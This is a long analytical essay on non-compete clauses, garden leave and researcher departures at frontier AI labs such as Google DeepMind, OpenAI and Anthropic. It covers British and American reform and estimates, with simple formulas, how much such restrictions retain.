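Two companies in the same city might each lose ten engineers a year to the other. If both start enforcing non-compete clauses, each keeps its ten and can report that the policy works. The city has as many engineers as before, but it no longer gains twenty people a year who know how both companies do things.

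This loss appears to cause much of the damage. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforceability cut the number of patents that built on another company's work by twice as much as it cut other patents. Patents also fell most in the technologies where inventors' moves fell most. Listed companies spent more on research but produced about 27 per cent fewer patents, so keeping their own staff did not make up for what they no longer learned from newcomers.

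A region also loses skill when someone changes field to avoid a clause. The economist Clemens Mueller, in *How Reduced Labor Mobility Can Lead to Inefficient Reallocation of Human Capital*, followed about half a million American inventors. After enforceability increased, they became 67 per cent more likely to move to another industry, and those who moved because of the increase became 30 per cent less productive. The effect was strongest among the young and the highly skilled. A count of residents doesn't show this loss because the inventor has stayed, though her old employer, the rival and the state have all lost some of her skill.

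These studies measure laws that apply to every employer in a state, so they do not show what happens when one company uses non-compete clauses and its competitors do not. That company could stop its own staff from leaving for competitors and still hire theirs, which may be part of the attraction for a firm like Google DeepMind. The clauses might also discourage people from joining. Jasjit Singh, one of Marx's co-authors, asks in INSEAD Knowledge's *Why non-compete agreements are not always good business* whether the best engineers avoid employers and regions where they would have to sign. But a clause can deter only applicants who know about it, and most of the engineers in Marx's survey found out after they had accepted the job.

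## Non-compete clauses and departures at frontier AI labs

Google DeepMind's non-compete clauses have been in the news since spring 2025, so engineers considering a job at its London office can learn about them before they sign. DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, is one of the *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It can make some of its British staff wait before they join a competitor. Three of its main rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are based in California, where courts won't enforce non-compete clauses, so their staff there can join DeepMind straight away. DeepMind's clauses may still have an effect, even though many well-known researchers have left.

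### DeepMind's contracts

In March 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, posted on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair", asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He urged them not to sign such contracts. He was not a neutral source, since by his own account the staff were also asking him for jobs.

In April 2025, TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reported that people working on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, could not join a rival for a set period after they quit, commonly six months. Some senior researchers had a year of paid garden leave.

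Even with pay, the staff worried more about losing time. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked Business Insider. Google pays the salary in return for that delay.

Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". This wording matches the reasonableness test in English law. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, a clause must protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than necessary. Trade secrets count as such an interest, so Google would have a reasonable case for enforcing a six-month non-compete against someone who knew how it was training the next Gemini, and a weaker case against an engineer who maintained internal websites. Google has not disclosed how many people have a clause, so outsiders can't tell how selective it is.

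TechRepublic found that some of DeepMind's British staff were considering moving to California to avoid the clauses. In 2023, California extended its ban on non-competes to agreements people had signed elsewhere. If DeepMind's researchers leave, as some of Michigan's inventors did after 1985, Britain will lose some of its AI researchers because of a contract meant to protect a London lab. Nobody has counted how many have left.

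### British reform

On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate so that non-compete clauses would stop being a "barrier to hiring for our most promising startups and scaling firms". AI companies had campaigned for this. In September Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, had published an open letter signed by 20 founders against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to InternetUA.

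The headline of Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) went further than Burnham had. His speech gave neither the scope of the law nor a timetable, as Ingham (2026) points out in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. The Budget later that month did little to clarify this, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Inaction would also have a precedent, since the previous government announced a three-month cap in May 2023 and then took no action. For now, the test of reasonableness still applies.

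The government's 2025 working paper on reform set out several options, and they would affect AI researchers very differently:

- A ban below a certain salary would not help them, because they earn too much. Australia's draft law of September 2026 has this limit. It would scrap the clauses only for workers who earn less than 190,100 Australian dollars a year, as the minister responsible explained (Leigh (2026), in *Doorstop Interview*).
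- A limit on length would help them. The working paper's example was three months, possibly varying with the size of the company, according to DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts*. That would halve a six-month clause.
- A complete ban would free them from the clause but perhaps not from the wait, since an employer could use garden leave instead.

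Britain's competition regulator wants to ban non-compete clauses for workers paid below a salary threshold and limit the clauses' length for those paid above it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026).

Burnham's wording would also allow a law that depends on who is hiring. A DeepMind researcher might be free to join Inherent Labs at once but have to wait six months to join Meta. Start-ups would get what they asked for, and Google would keep its protection against its largest competitors.

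Firms may well respond to a ban on non-competes by switching to garden leave, as *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) predicts. Someone on garden leave is usually still an employee serving a notice period, so a law about what people may do after their employment ends would not cover them. DeepMind already uses garden leave for the longest waits it imposes on departing staff. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will also look at long notice periods, and for senior AI researchers that may matter more than the promised law on non-competes.

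Most of the opposition comes from finance, where non-competes last longer than at DeepMind. Portfolio managers at some leading hedge funds must stay out of the market for 18 months to two years, and analysts for about a year, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*. Industry representatives argue that the clauses protect intellectual property, client relationships and firms' spending on staff development. AI labs could make the same arguments about intellectual property and staff development.

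### The United States after the failed federal ban

The Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer regulator, adopted a national ban on non-compete clauses in April 2024, and opponents sued almost immediately. Techdirt's *FTC Bans Non-Competes, Sparks Instant Lawsuit* (2024) welcomed the policy but doubted that the commission had the authority to impose it. A federal court later struck the ban down, and states have since passed their own limits, many for healthcare workers, according to Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails*. The commission then opened a public inquiry into the clauses, as a legal briefing on Mondaq notes, but the inquiry does not invalidate any contracts.

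The United States has no federal ban on non-compete clauses, so whether they are enforceable depends on the state. The lack of a federal ban has made little difference to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, because California's ban already covered their staff there.

### Who left DeepMind, and where they went

In summer 2026 DeepMind lost several of its most famous researchers. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, went to OpenAI in June. Within a day John Jumper left for Anthropic. He had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with three other senior people to found a company called Discovery Loop.

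The moves of a few well-known researchers are a poor guide to those of thousands of others. The British company Zeki Data looked at 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported the results in the Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The main measure is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves.

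| Company | Period | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | not reported |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

(DeepMind's growth figure is a single average, so it appears twice.)

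Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the study, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Non-compete clauses are meant to prevent or delay such moves to direct competitors. Others started companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left early in 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. By September he had recruited six "cofounders", some of whom had also worked at DeepMind (Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

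DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Its non-compete clauses may have contributed by deterring applicants, but Mistral, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were also hiring in the region, and their competition alone could explain the fall.

Zeki's data exclude managers and executives, so some of the best-known departures may be missing, and they may undercount staff who share little about themselves online. People on garden leave may also wait until their new jobs start to update their public profiles, so the most recent departures could appear late.

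DeepMind may have gained more specialists in large language models and related systems than it lost, although Nolan reports a "net loss" in this area. Nolan bases this on the specialists' share of each group, which was 19.2 per cent of leavers but only 15.6 per cent of joiners. The two groups differ in size, so a smaller share of joiners can still be more people. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost.

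### Why the figures cannot settle whether clauses work

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures depends as much on hiring as on leaving, so its fall from 12 to 2 does not by itself show that the lab has become worse at keeping people. A lab that loses 50 people a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 600 and 2 if it hires 100, but its staff are no more likely to quit in the second case.

Growth rates make it possible to estimate how many people actually left. If a lab hires *r* people for each one who leaves, and its staff grows by *g* per cent in a year, then the number who left for every 100 people it had at the start is

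*d* = *g* / (*r* − 1)

For OpenAI this gives 97 / 4.7, or about 21 departures, and for Anthropic 152 / 21, or about 7. These figures are rough, because the ratios are for 2025 and the growth rates are averages over several years, but they suggest that OpenAI lost people at about three times Anthropic's rate. Non-compete clauses cannot explain the difference, because both companies are in California and cannot rely on such clauses there.

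The same calculation for DeepMind in 2026 requires knowing how fast it was growing that summer. At its average growth rate of 27 per cent, it would have been losing about 27 people a year for every 100, but only 5 if growth had slowed to 5 per cent.

Even a reliable count of departures would not show the clauses' effect, because nobody knows how many people would have left without them, and there is no comparison group like the one economists had for Michigan. Zeki's ratios for DeepMind are worldwide, so they combine London researchers who have a clause with colleagues who don't, including those in California. Comparing the two groups would also be misleading. If Google does use the clauses selectively, it has given them to the people rivals most want to hire, who would probably leave more often than their colleagues under any contract.

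Several other things changed at DeepMind between 2023 and 2026. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Google had also reorganised the lab around Gemini. One former engineer said people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

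In April 2025, the same month the press reported the non-compete terms, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. Google had a reason to delay the papers, since rivals can read them as soon as they are public. But scientists build their reputations on papers, so some may have left because of the delays.

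The ratio is also the wrong measure of a clause meant to cause delay. Suppose a Gemini engineer resigns in January, spends six months on garden leave and starts at Anthropic in July. Zeki counts one departure, as it would if she had started in February. But the clause has delayed Anthropic's access to her knowledge by five months, as Google intended. A better test would measure how long researchers wait between leaving one lab and starting at the next, and whether their knowledge is still useful by then.

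British reform could provide the missing comparison. If Parliament capped non-compete clauses at three months, researchers could see whether DeepMind's London staff left more often or started new jobs sooner, and compare them with its Californian staff, whose contracts would not have changed. Until then, Zeki's data show at most that DeepMind's clauses have not outweighed employees' reasons for leaving.

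### How labs hold people without a non-compete clause

In California, labs keep researchers mainly by making it expensive to leave. They pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $8 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $6 million, or $18 million if the company has tripled in value by then. This may be one reason Anthropic, whose value has risen fast, loses few people.

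Retention pay works much like unvested shares, since a researcher receives the bonus only if she is still at the company on a certain date. Unlike a non-compete clause, both cost her the same wherever she goes. A researcher who leaves OpenAI to teach at a university loses as many unvested shares as one who leaves for Google. Since only money is at stake, a rival can match what she loses.

Even this hold is weaker on the best researchers, because they are now so scarce. Pay packages for a few of them reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and their perks include favourable vesting schedules, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Those schedules presumably let them own their shares sooner and lose less by leaving.

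Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law protect a company's information without restricting where its former employees work. Canadian HR Reporter's *OpenAI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026), which relied partly on the broadcaster CTV, describes a recent dispute between Apple and OpenAI. Apple sued first, in 2026, alleging that one of its employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI. OpenAI later filed its own case, alleging that someone who had worked on its chips showed senior Apple leaders 1,000 files about an unreleased product, months before Apple started making its own AI products. Apple replied that there was no evidence for this and that it has procedures to stop new staff from sharing a former employer's information. The dispute was still going on in October.

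Both lawsuits began after the alleged leak, whereas a non-compete clause might have kept the employee from joining the other company. In a trade secret case, the company must show that particular information was secret and that someone took or used it. This is easier to show when someone copied files, which often leaves a record, than when an engineer merely remembers which of her old lab's experiments failed and steers her new team away from them.

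A lawsuit between competitors is also a slow and expensive way to protect information. Jasmine El Hamidi, a Toronto employment lawyer quoted in the same article, says competitors rarely sue each other directly. The threat of a lawsuit may matter more than lawsuits themselves, since it gives the new employer a reason to tell recruits to leave their files behind.

### Staff who object to what their lab is doing

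Some researchers leave because they disagree with their employer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. Alex Turner left DeepMind over Google's AI deal with the Pentagon.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he first tried to stop the deal from inside. He appealed to Jeff Dean and proposed a framework that nobody evaluated, but Google signed anyway. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, left in October because of Google's growing military work.

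On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging others to follow.

A non-compete clause would not usually stop someone from taking that advice, since a university or a charity is not a rival, but it would delay a researcher moving to a lab she considered more careful. If many staff could make that move easily, labs would have to compete for them on safety as well as pay. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives already have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. That pressure would weaken if researchers had to spend a year at home before working for anyone else.

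Unvested shares affect every objector, whatever she plans to do next. They also give her a financial reason to keep quiet while she stays, because a scandal could reduce their value.

Liguori's contract contained a different restriction, which in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She told the BBC that she had decided to ignore it. Other British employees then found similar terms in their own contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), and dozens joined an internal discussion. Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees, and it removed the lifelong part from new contracts. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) explains that staff want it removed from old contracts too, because they don't want to depend on an executive's assurance. Nearly all of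 this comes from a Washington Post investigation based on one contract and two anonymous employees, though Google's reply confirms that the term existed.

British law protects some whistleblowers even after they leave a job, but not everyone who criticises a former employer. A researcher would need legal advice to know whether she was protected. One DeepMind employee thought the term worked even if no court would uphold it: "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

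Many objectors have stayed and organised instead of leaving. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition on pacing AI development. At OpenAI, researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Staff say they also helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers, and it has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI, however, attributes its positions to how quickly its technology is advancing.

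These researchers have influence partly because they could leave and would be very hard to replace. Bengio's appeal therefore has a drawback, since a lab has fewer people to argue with its executives once its most worried employees have all left. But leaving can also strengthen the people who stay, as Hirschman concluded from the events of 1989 in East Germany. After Coxon resigned, several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns.

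On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Outsiders don't know what the information was, so they cannot judge whether the company was protecting its security or punishing dissent.

### The security argument

Labs have secrets worth protecting, some for reasons beyond profit. A senior researcher may know how to make a model much better at hacking, or which requests get past its safeguards. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to pass this on, but if she breaks it, a court can only award damages, since the rival's engineers will already know what she told them. Six months of garden leave at least gives the lab time to fix a weakness before she starts work elsewhere.

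A delay before departing researchers can join a competitor could also make it easier for a lab to be careful. Suppose DeepMind finds a powerful new training method and wants to spend four months testing it for dangers. It has less reason to wait if three of the people who know the method can start at a competitor next week.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) argues that some businesses will invest in Britain only if they can enforce such protections, particularly where staff know highly valuable trade secrets. A firm that advises employers would be expected to take this view, but it is plausible for a company deciding where to put its most sensitive research.

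The security argument is strongest for a short, paid restriction on the few people who know a particular secret. It is weaker for DeepMind's clauses as a whole. Google's Californian staff can know the same things about Gemini and can leave for OpenAI without waiting, so the British clauses protect only what the Californians don't know. The clauses also don't stop a spy, a hacker or a careless employee who never changes jobs. Security cannot justify a lifelong ban on criticism, because Liguori could object to Google's military work without revealing anything about how its models are built.

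## How AI expertise differs from craft skill, and what a restriction would retain

A Huguenot weaver's skill was worth as much to Prussia in 1686 as in 1685, so delaying him by six months would have done France almost no good. Google pays some departing DeepMind staff to wait before joining a competitor because it expects what they know to go out of date. How quickly knowledge loses its value is one of six differences between a weaver and an AI researcher that affect how much a restriction can retain.

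| | Weaver in 1685 | AI researcher in 2026 | Effect on what a restriction retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Most of the skill | Much of the judgement, but many secrets are quick to explain | Lower |
| Channels that need no people | Letters, samples of cloth | Papers, downloadable models, model outputs, copied files | Much lower |
| Equipment | A loom, which the host could supply | Vast computing power, which the employer owns | Little to protect unless the rival has as much |
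| Ageing of knowledge | Decades | Months to a few years | A short delay achieves more, and a long ban adds less |
| Work done by machines | Very little | A growing share of the research | Unclear |
| Welcome abroad | Houses, tax relief, travel money | Visa caps and fees in the United States | An exit ban has fewer departures to prevent |

### Tacit skills and short secrets

A weaver's secrets were hard to steal because they were mostly tacit. A visitor could watch a master at a silk loom all afternoon and still be unable to do the work. In AI research, a secret can be very valuable yet easy to explain. A lab might spend $50 million on experiments to find the best order in which to show a model its training data, and the answer might fit in a sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the research organisation RAND, lists a few lines of code, a brief conversation and a glimpse of a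 screen among the ways such an answer can get out.

Other parts of the job are closer to weaving. Researchers learn by practice which experiments are worth running and when a strange result is just a bug. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that AI specialists pick up such skills in highly capable firms, and that other firms gain access to these skills by hiring those specialists.

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. They gave each firm a score, which was higher if its recruits came from other high-scoring firms. When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its value the next year was about 2.3 per cent higher than its assets and the size of its AI workforce would predict. Where new staff come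 from therefore seems to matter, as well as how many there are. But firms with good prospects may simply attract people from the best employers, and the data end before the current AI boom.

People close to the labs disagree about how much insiders know that outsiders don't. A press report reprinted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* describes "tribal knowledge" among top researchers that is almost impossible to replicate, though the phrase comes from one unnamed person. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say they think the labs have little "secret sauce". Buck guesses that an insider's information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That guess concerns information that would help a well-connected outsider make AI safer, and a rival lab looking for training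 methods might put the figure higher.

One of their examples is the *Chinchilla scaling laws*, which tell a developer how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data. DeepMind published these in 2022, but people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. If they had worked the laws out independently, keeping every DeepMind researcher in London would not have protected the discovery.

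AI may also codify tacit knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that a language model can infer an expert's unstated rules from the expert's decisions and pass them on to novices. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) argues that know-how that once required close human contact is becoming possible to copy on a large scale. A lab that recorded its researchers' work in this way would lose less when one of them left and would have less need of a non-compete clause, although someone could steal the record.

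### Knowledge that travels without anyone moving

Louis XIV's guards could search ships for people leaving France, but AI knowledge can spread abroad without anyone emigrating. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, and engineers can study how it works without meeting its makers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to the AI research organisation Epoch AI. Chip and AI analysts at SemiAnalysis found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier.

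Four months may be too short an estimate. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, in which case the private ones give a better idea of the real gap.

Part of the catching up comes from *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Buck and Anders think developers of open-weight models have probably used a good deal of it, so the gap in performance understates how far behind those developers' methods are. Distillation gives a rival much of the benefit of someone's expertise but less of the expertise itself. A rough equivalent in 1685 would have been a loom that could copy any silk put in front of it, so that its owner could sell Lyon's patterns without learning how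 Lyon's masters designed new ones.

Employees can also take knowledge with them in files. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes several lawsuits in which AI companies accuse staff of taking secrets during their last days at work and then going straight to a competitor. A non-compete clause might have delayed the new job, but the files would already have been gone.

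Know-how can pass to a rival at a job interview. Elon Musk's company xAI accused one of its former engineers of revealing training techniques for its model Grok 4 in a presentation to OpenAI recruiters. A judge dismissed xAI's trade secret claim against OpenAI, partly because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that OpenAI then asked for more than a million dollars in legal fees. Garden leave would have begun too late to prevent any disclosure at the presentation.

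Anthropic evidently believes that written information alone could help its competitors. In autumn 2026 it let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

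Labs can close some of these channels by delaying papers, as DeepMind has, or keeping a discovery to a small team. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, accepts that such secrecy could slow them considerably, though they still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some progress. All of this reduces what a restriction on people can retain, especially for results that users can see.

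### Computing power that the employer owns

The Elector of Brandenburg could help a weaver buy the loom he needed, but an AI researcher needs computing power on a scale that only a few companies have.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much this matters. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted an equation that in simplified form is

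log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computing power) + period + company + remainder

The period term represents methods that spread through the whole field. The company term represents what one developer does better than others with the same computing power. The remainder is specific to each model.

A model that answers half the questions correctly would reach about 69 per cent with ten times the computing power. The methods the whole field adopted between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as increasing computing power about 7.5 times, which would take that model to about 67 per cent. But the computing power behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the same period, enough to take a model from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

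Company know-how matters more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same score. However, the estimated company effect also includes good data and stronger models to learn from, which an engineer can't take away in her head. Within each company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their computing power as those at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for one task may do badly on a general test. The rest suggests that even people who have the know-how cannot apply it reliably.

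*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it reconstructs at 2023 levels of computing power. These are the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. Both help more when the developer has more computing power, so such an idea is worth less when a researcher takes it to a small company.

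A researcher at a frontier lab therefore has less reason to leave for a start-up than a weaver had to set up on his own, and does the lab less harm by leaving. Money does not entirely solve the start-up's problem. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in 2025, but within months it was losing researchers to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that new labs struggle to compete with established ones. Demand for chips also still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

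Moves between frontier labs are different, since the new employer also has plenty of computing power. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that labs struggle to keep elite researchers even when they offer vast computing resources. This supports a clause that names a few large competitors rather than one that covers every AI company.

The importance of computing power is still disputed. The data of Mertens and colleagues stop in March 2025, when models that reason at length before answering had only just appeared. RAND is more worried about methods. It estimates that better algorithms provide roughly a threefold gain in effective computing power every year, and warns that someone who stole such methods could skip years of work. Its estimate is close to the 7.5-fold gain over about 20 months, which comes to a little over threefold a year. The value of such methods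 depends on the rival. A government that cannot buy enough chips may value an engineer who can do more with fewer of them, even if the engineer would add little at a company that can buy more.

### How quickly the knowledge ages

Hornung could still detect the Huguenots' effect on Prussian cloth-making a century after they arrived, whereas an AI method can be obsolete within a year or two.

RAND's estimate that the field triples its efficiency every year gives a rough idea of how quickly a method loses value. At that rate, a method that was the best available last January needs three times as much computing power this January as the new best method. By that measure, it loses half its value in about 7.6 months (12 × log 2 / log 3), or in under four months if progress has since become twice as fast. These figures apply to a particular method, not to everything a researcher knows, and someone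 who is good at choosing experiments will probably still be good at it in five years.

Product secrets have lasted about as long. Buck and Anders note that OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the approach behind its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. They think labs now release models sooner because competition is stronger. But if one lab gained a large lead, it could keep its best models to itself, and an insider's knowledge would then stay valuable for longer.

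AI researchers' knowledge goes out of date quickly, which favours garden leave. It also weakens the case for an exit ban lasting many years, at least if the purpose is to protect what someone knew when the ban began.

### AI systems that do the research

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, which the looms of 1685 could not do. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other labs' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found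 it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments as well. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

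software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much departures slow progress. If people do all the work, losing a tenth of a lab's researchers slows progress by about 5.6 per cent. If AI systems do half of the work, the same loss removes only a twentieth of the lab's total labour and slows progress by about 2.8 per cent, so the lab has less reason to hold on to its staff.

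This calculation treats people and AI systems as interchangeable, and they may not be. Thomas Kwa, of METR, argues that the speedup in coding overstates the speedup in research if other work is the bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree. A researcher who spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to test can at most double her output, even if writing code takes no time. If her judgement is the bottleneck, losing her would slow the lab more than the calculation implies. Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own real work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

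Automation also changes what a researcher can do after leaving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that labs have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. A researcher who leaves for a start-up loses access to these models and to the lab's chips, which may persuade some people to stay even without a contractual restriction. But a rival lab with strong AI assistants could get more out of her in less time. If she tells her new colleagues which of four approaches worked, their AI systems could run the experiments that night. Automation would then make tacit skill less important and secrets that can be told briefly more important. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

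### Visas instead of free houses

Brandenburg's ruler paid for refugees' travel and gave them empty houses. The American government has been trying to charge employers about $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners.

In June 2026 a federal judge struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling in July (Reuters, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a permanent fee of $103,265, Stan reported in August (*Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*, 2026). In September the administration renewed the fee that the courts had blocked and added other limits on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies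 Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

A frontier lab that offers someone millions of dollars can easily afford the fee, but a start-up may not be able to. *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the department's own estimate that the permanent fee would paralyse 76 per cent of small businesses, presumably those that sponsor such visas. Employers also cannot pay to avoid the yearly cap, which *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives as 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, across all occupations.

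These measures raise *C*, the cost of moving, in the formula for the Huguenots' decision to leave. They keep some foreign researchers at home, so an exit ban in their own country would prevent fewer departures. The effect may be modest for the best-known researchers, whose employers can pay the fee. An economist at the Wharton business school also told Osmonbekov that the fee could push jobs overseas. If visa rules stop an American company from bringing researchers to California and it opens an office for them in Toronto instead, the company still gets their knowledge.

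Visas matter much less when the restriction is a non-compete clause, because a researcher in London who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic's office there does not have to cross a border.

### An estimate for one lab

Departures are easy to count, so a lab may judge a rule by how many it prevents. The yearly effect on the number of staff also depends on applicants who stay away:

net gain = departures prevented − recruits deterred

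The estimate below uses these assumptions:

- Without the rule, the lab would lose 100 people a year. This is invented.
- The rule stops 60 of them. This is also invented, and generous for a non-compete clause.
- The lab hires *r* people for each one who leaves. The values of *r* are Zeki Data's ratios for DeepMind in summer 2026 (2) and for OpenAI (5.7) and Anthropic (22) in 2025.
- Everyone is equally useful, and the people who stay work as hard as before. Both assumptions are doubtful.

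If the rule cuts hiring by a fraction *x*, the net gain is 60 − 100*rx*, which falls to zero when *x* = 0.6/*r*.

| Hires per departure | Hires a year without the rule | Fall in hiring that cancels the gain | Net gain if hiring falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 30% | +40 people |
| 5.7 | 570 | 10.5% | +3 people |
| 22 | 2,200 | 2.7% | −160 people |

(The last two rows show what a lab with OpenAI's or Anthropic's hiring pattern would risk outside California.)

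A growing lab has the most to lose because the rule helps it keep staff, few of whom are leaving, but makes it harder to hire the many people it needs. With 22 hires for each departure, most of the people it will depend on in two years have not joined yet, and they can still choose a competitor that lets its staff leave freely. A lab that has stopped growing hires one person for each who leaves, and it would gain from the rule unless hiring fell by 60 per cent.

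The thresholds are much lower if the rule stops fewer people. Studies of American states suggest that enforceable non-compete clauses reduce departures by 8 to 20 per cent. If the rule stops 15 people rather than 60, the gain disappears when hiring falls by 7.5 per cent at the first lab, 2.6 per cent at the second and 0.7 per cent at the third. Nobody has measured how much such clauses reduce applications to AI labs. A lab could avoid the fall in hiring by paying recruits more, but the extra pay would then be a cost of the rule.

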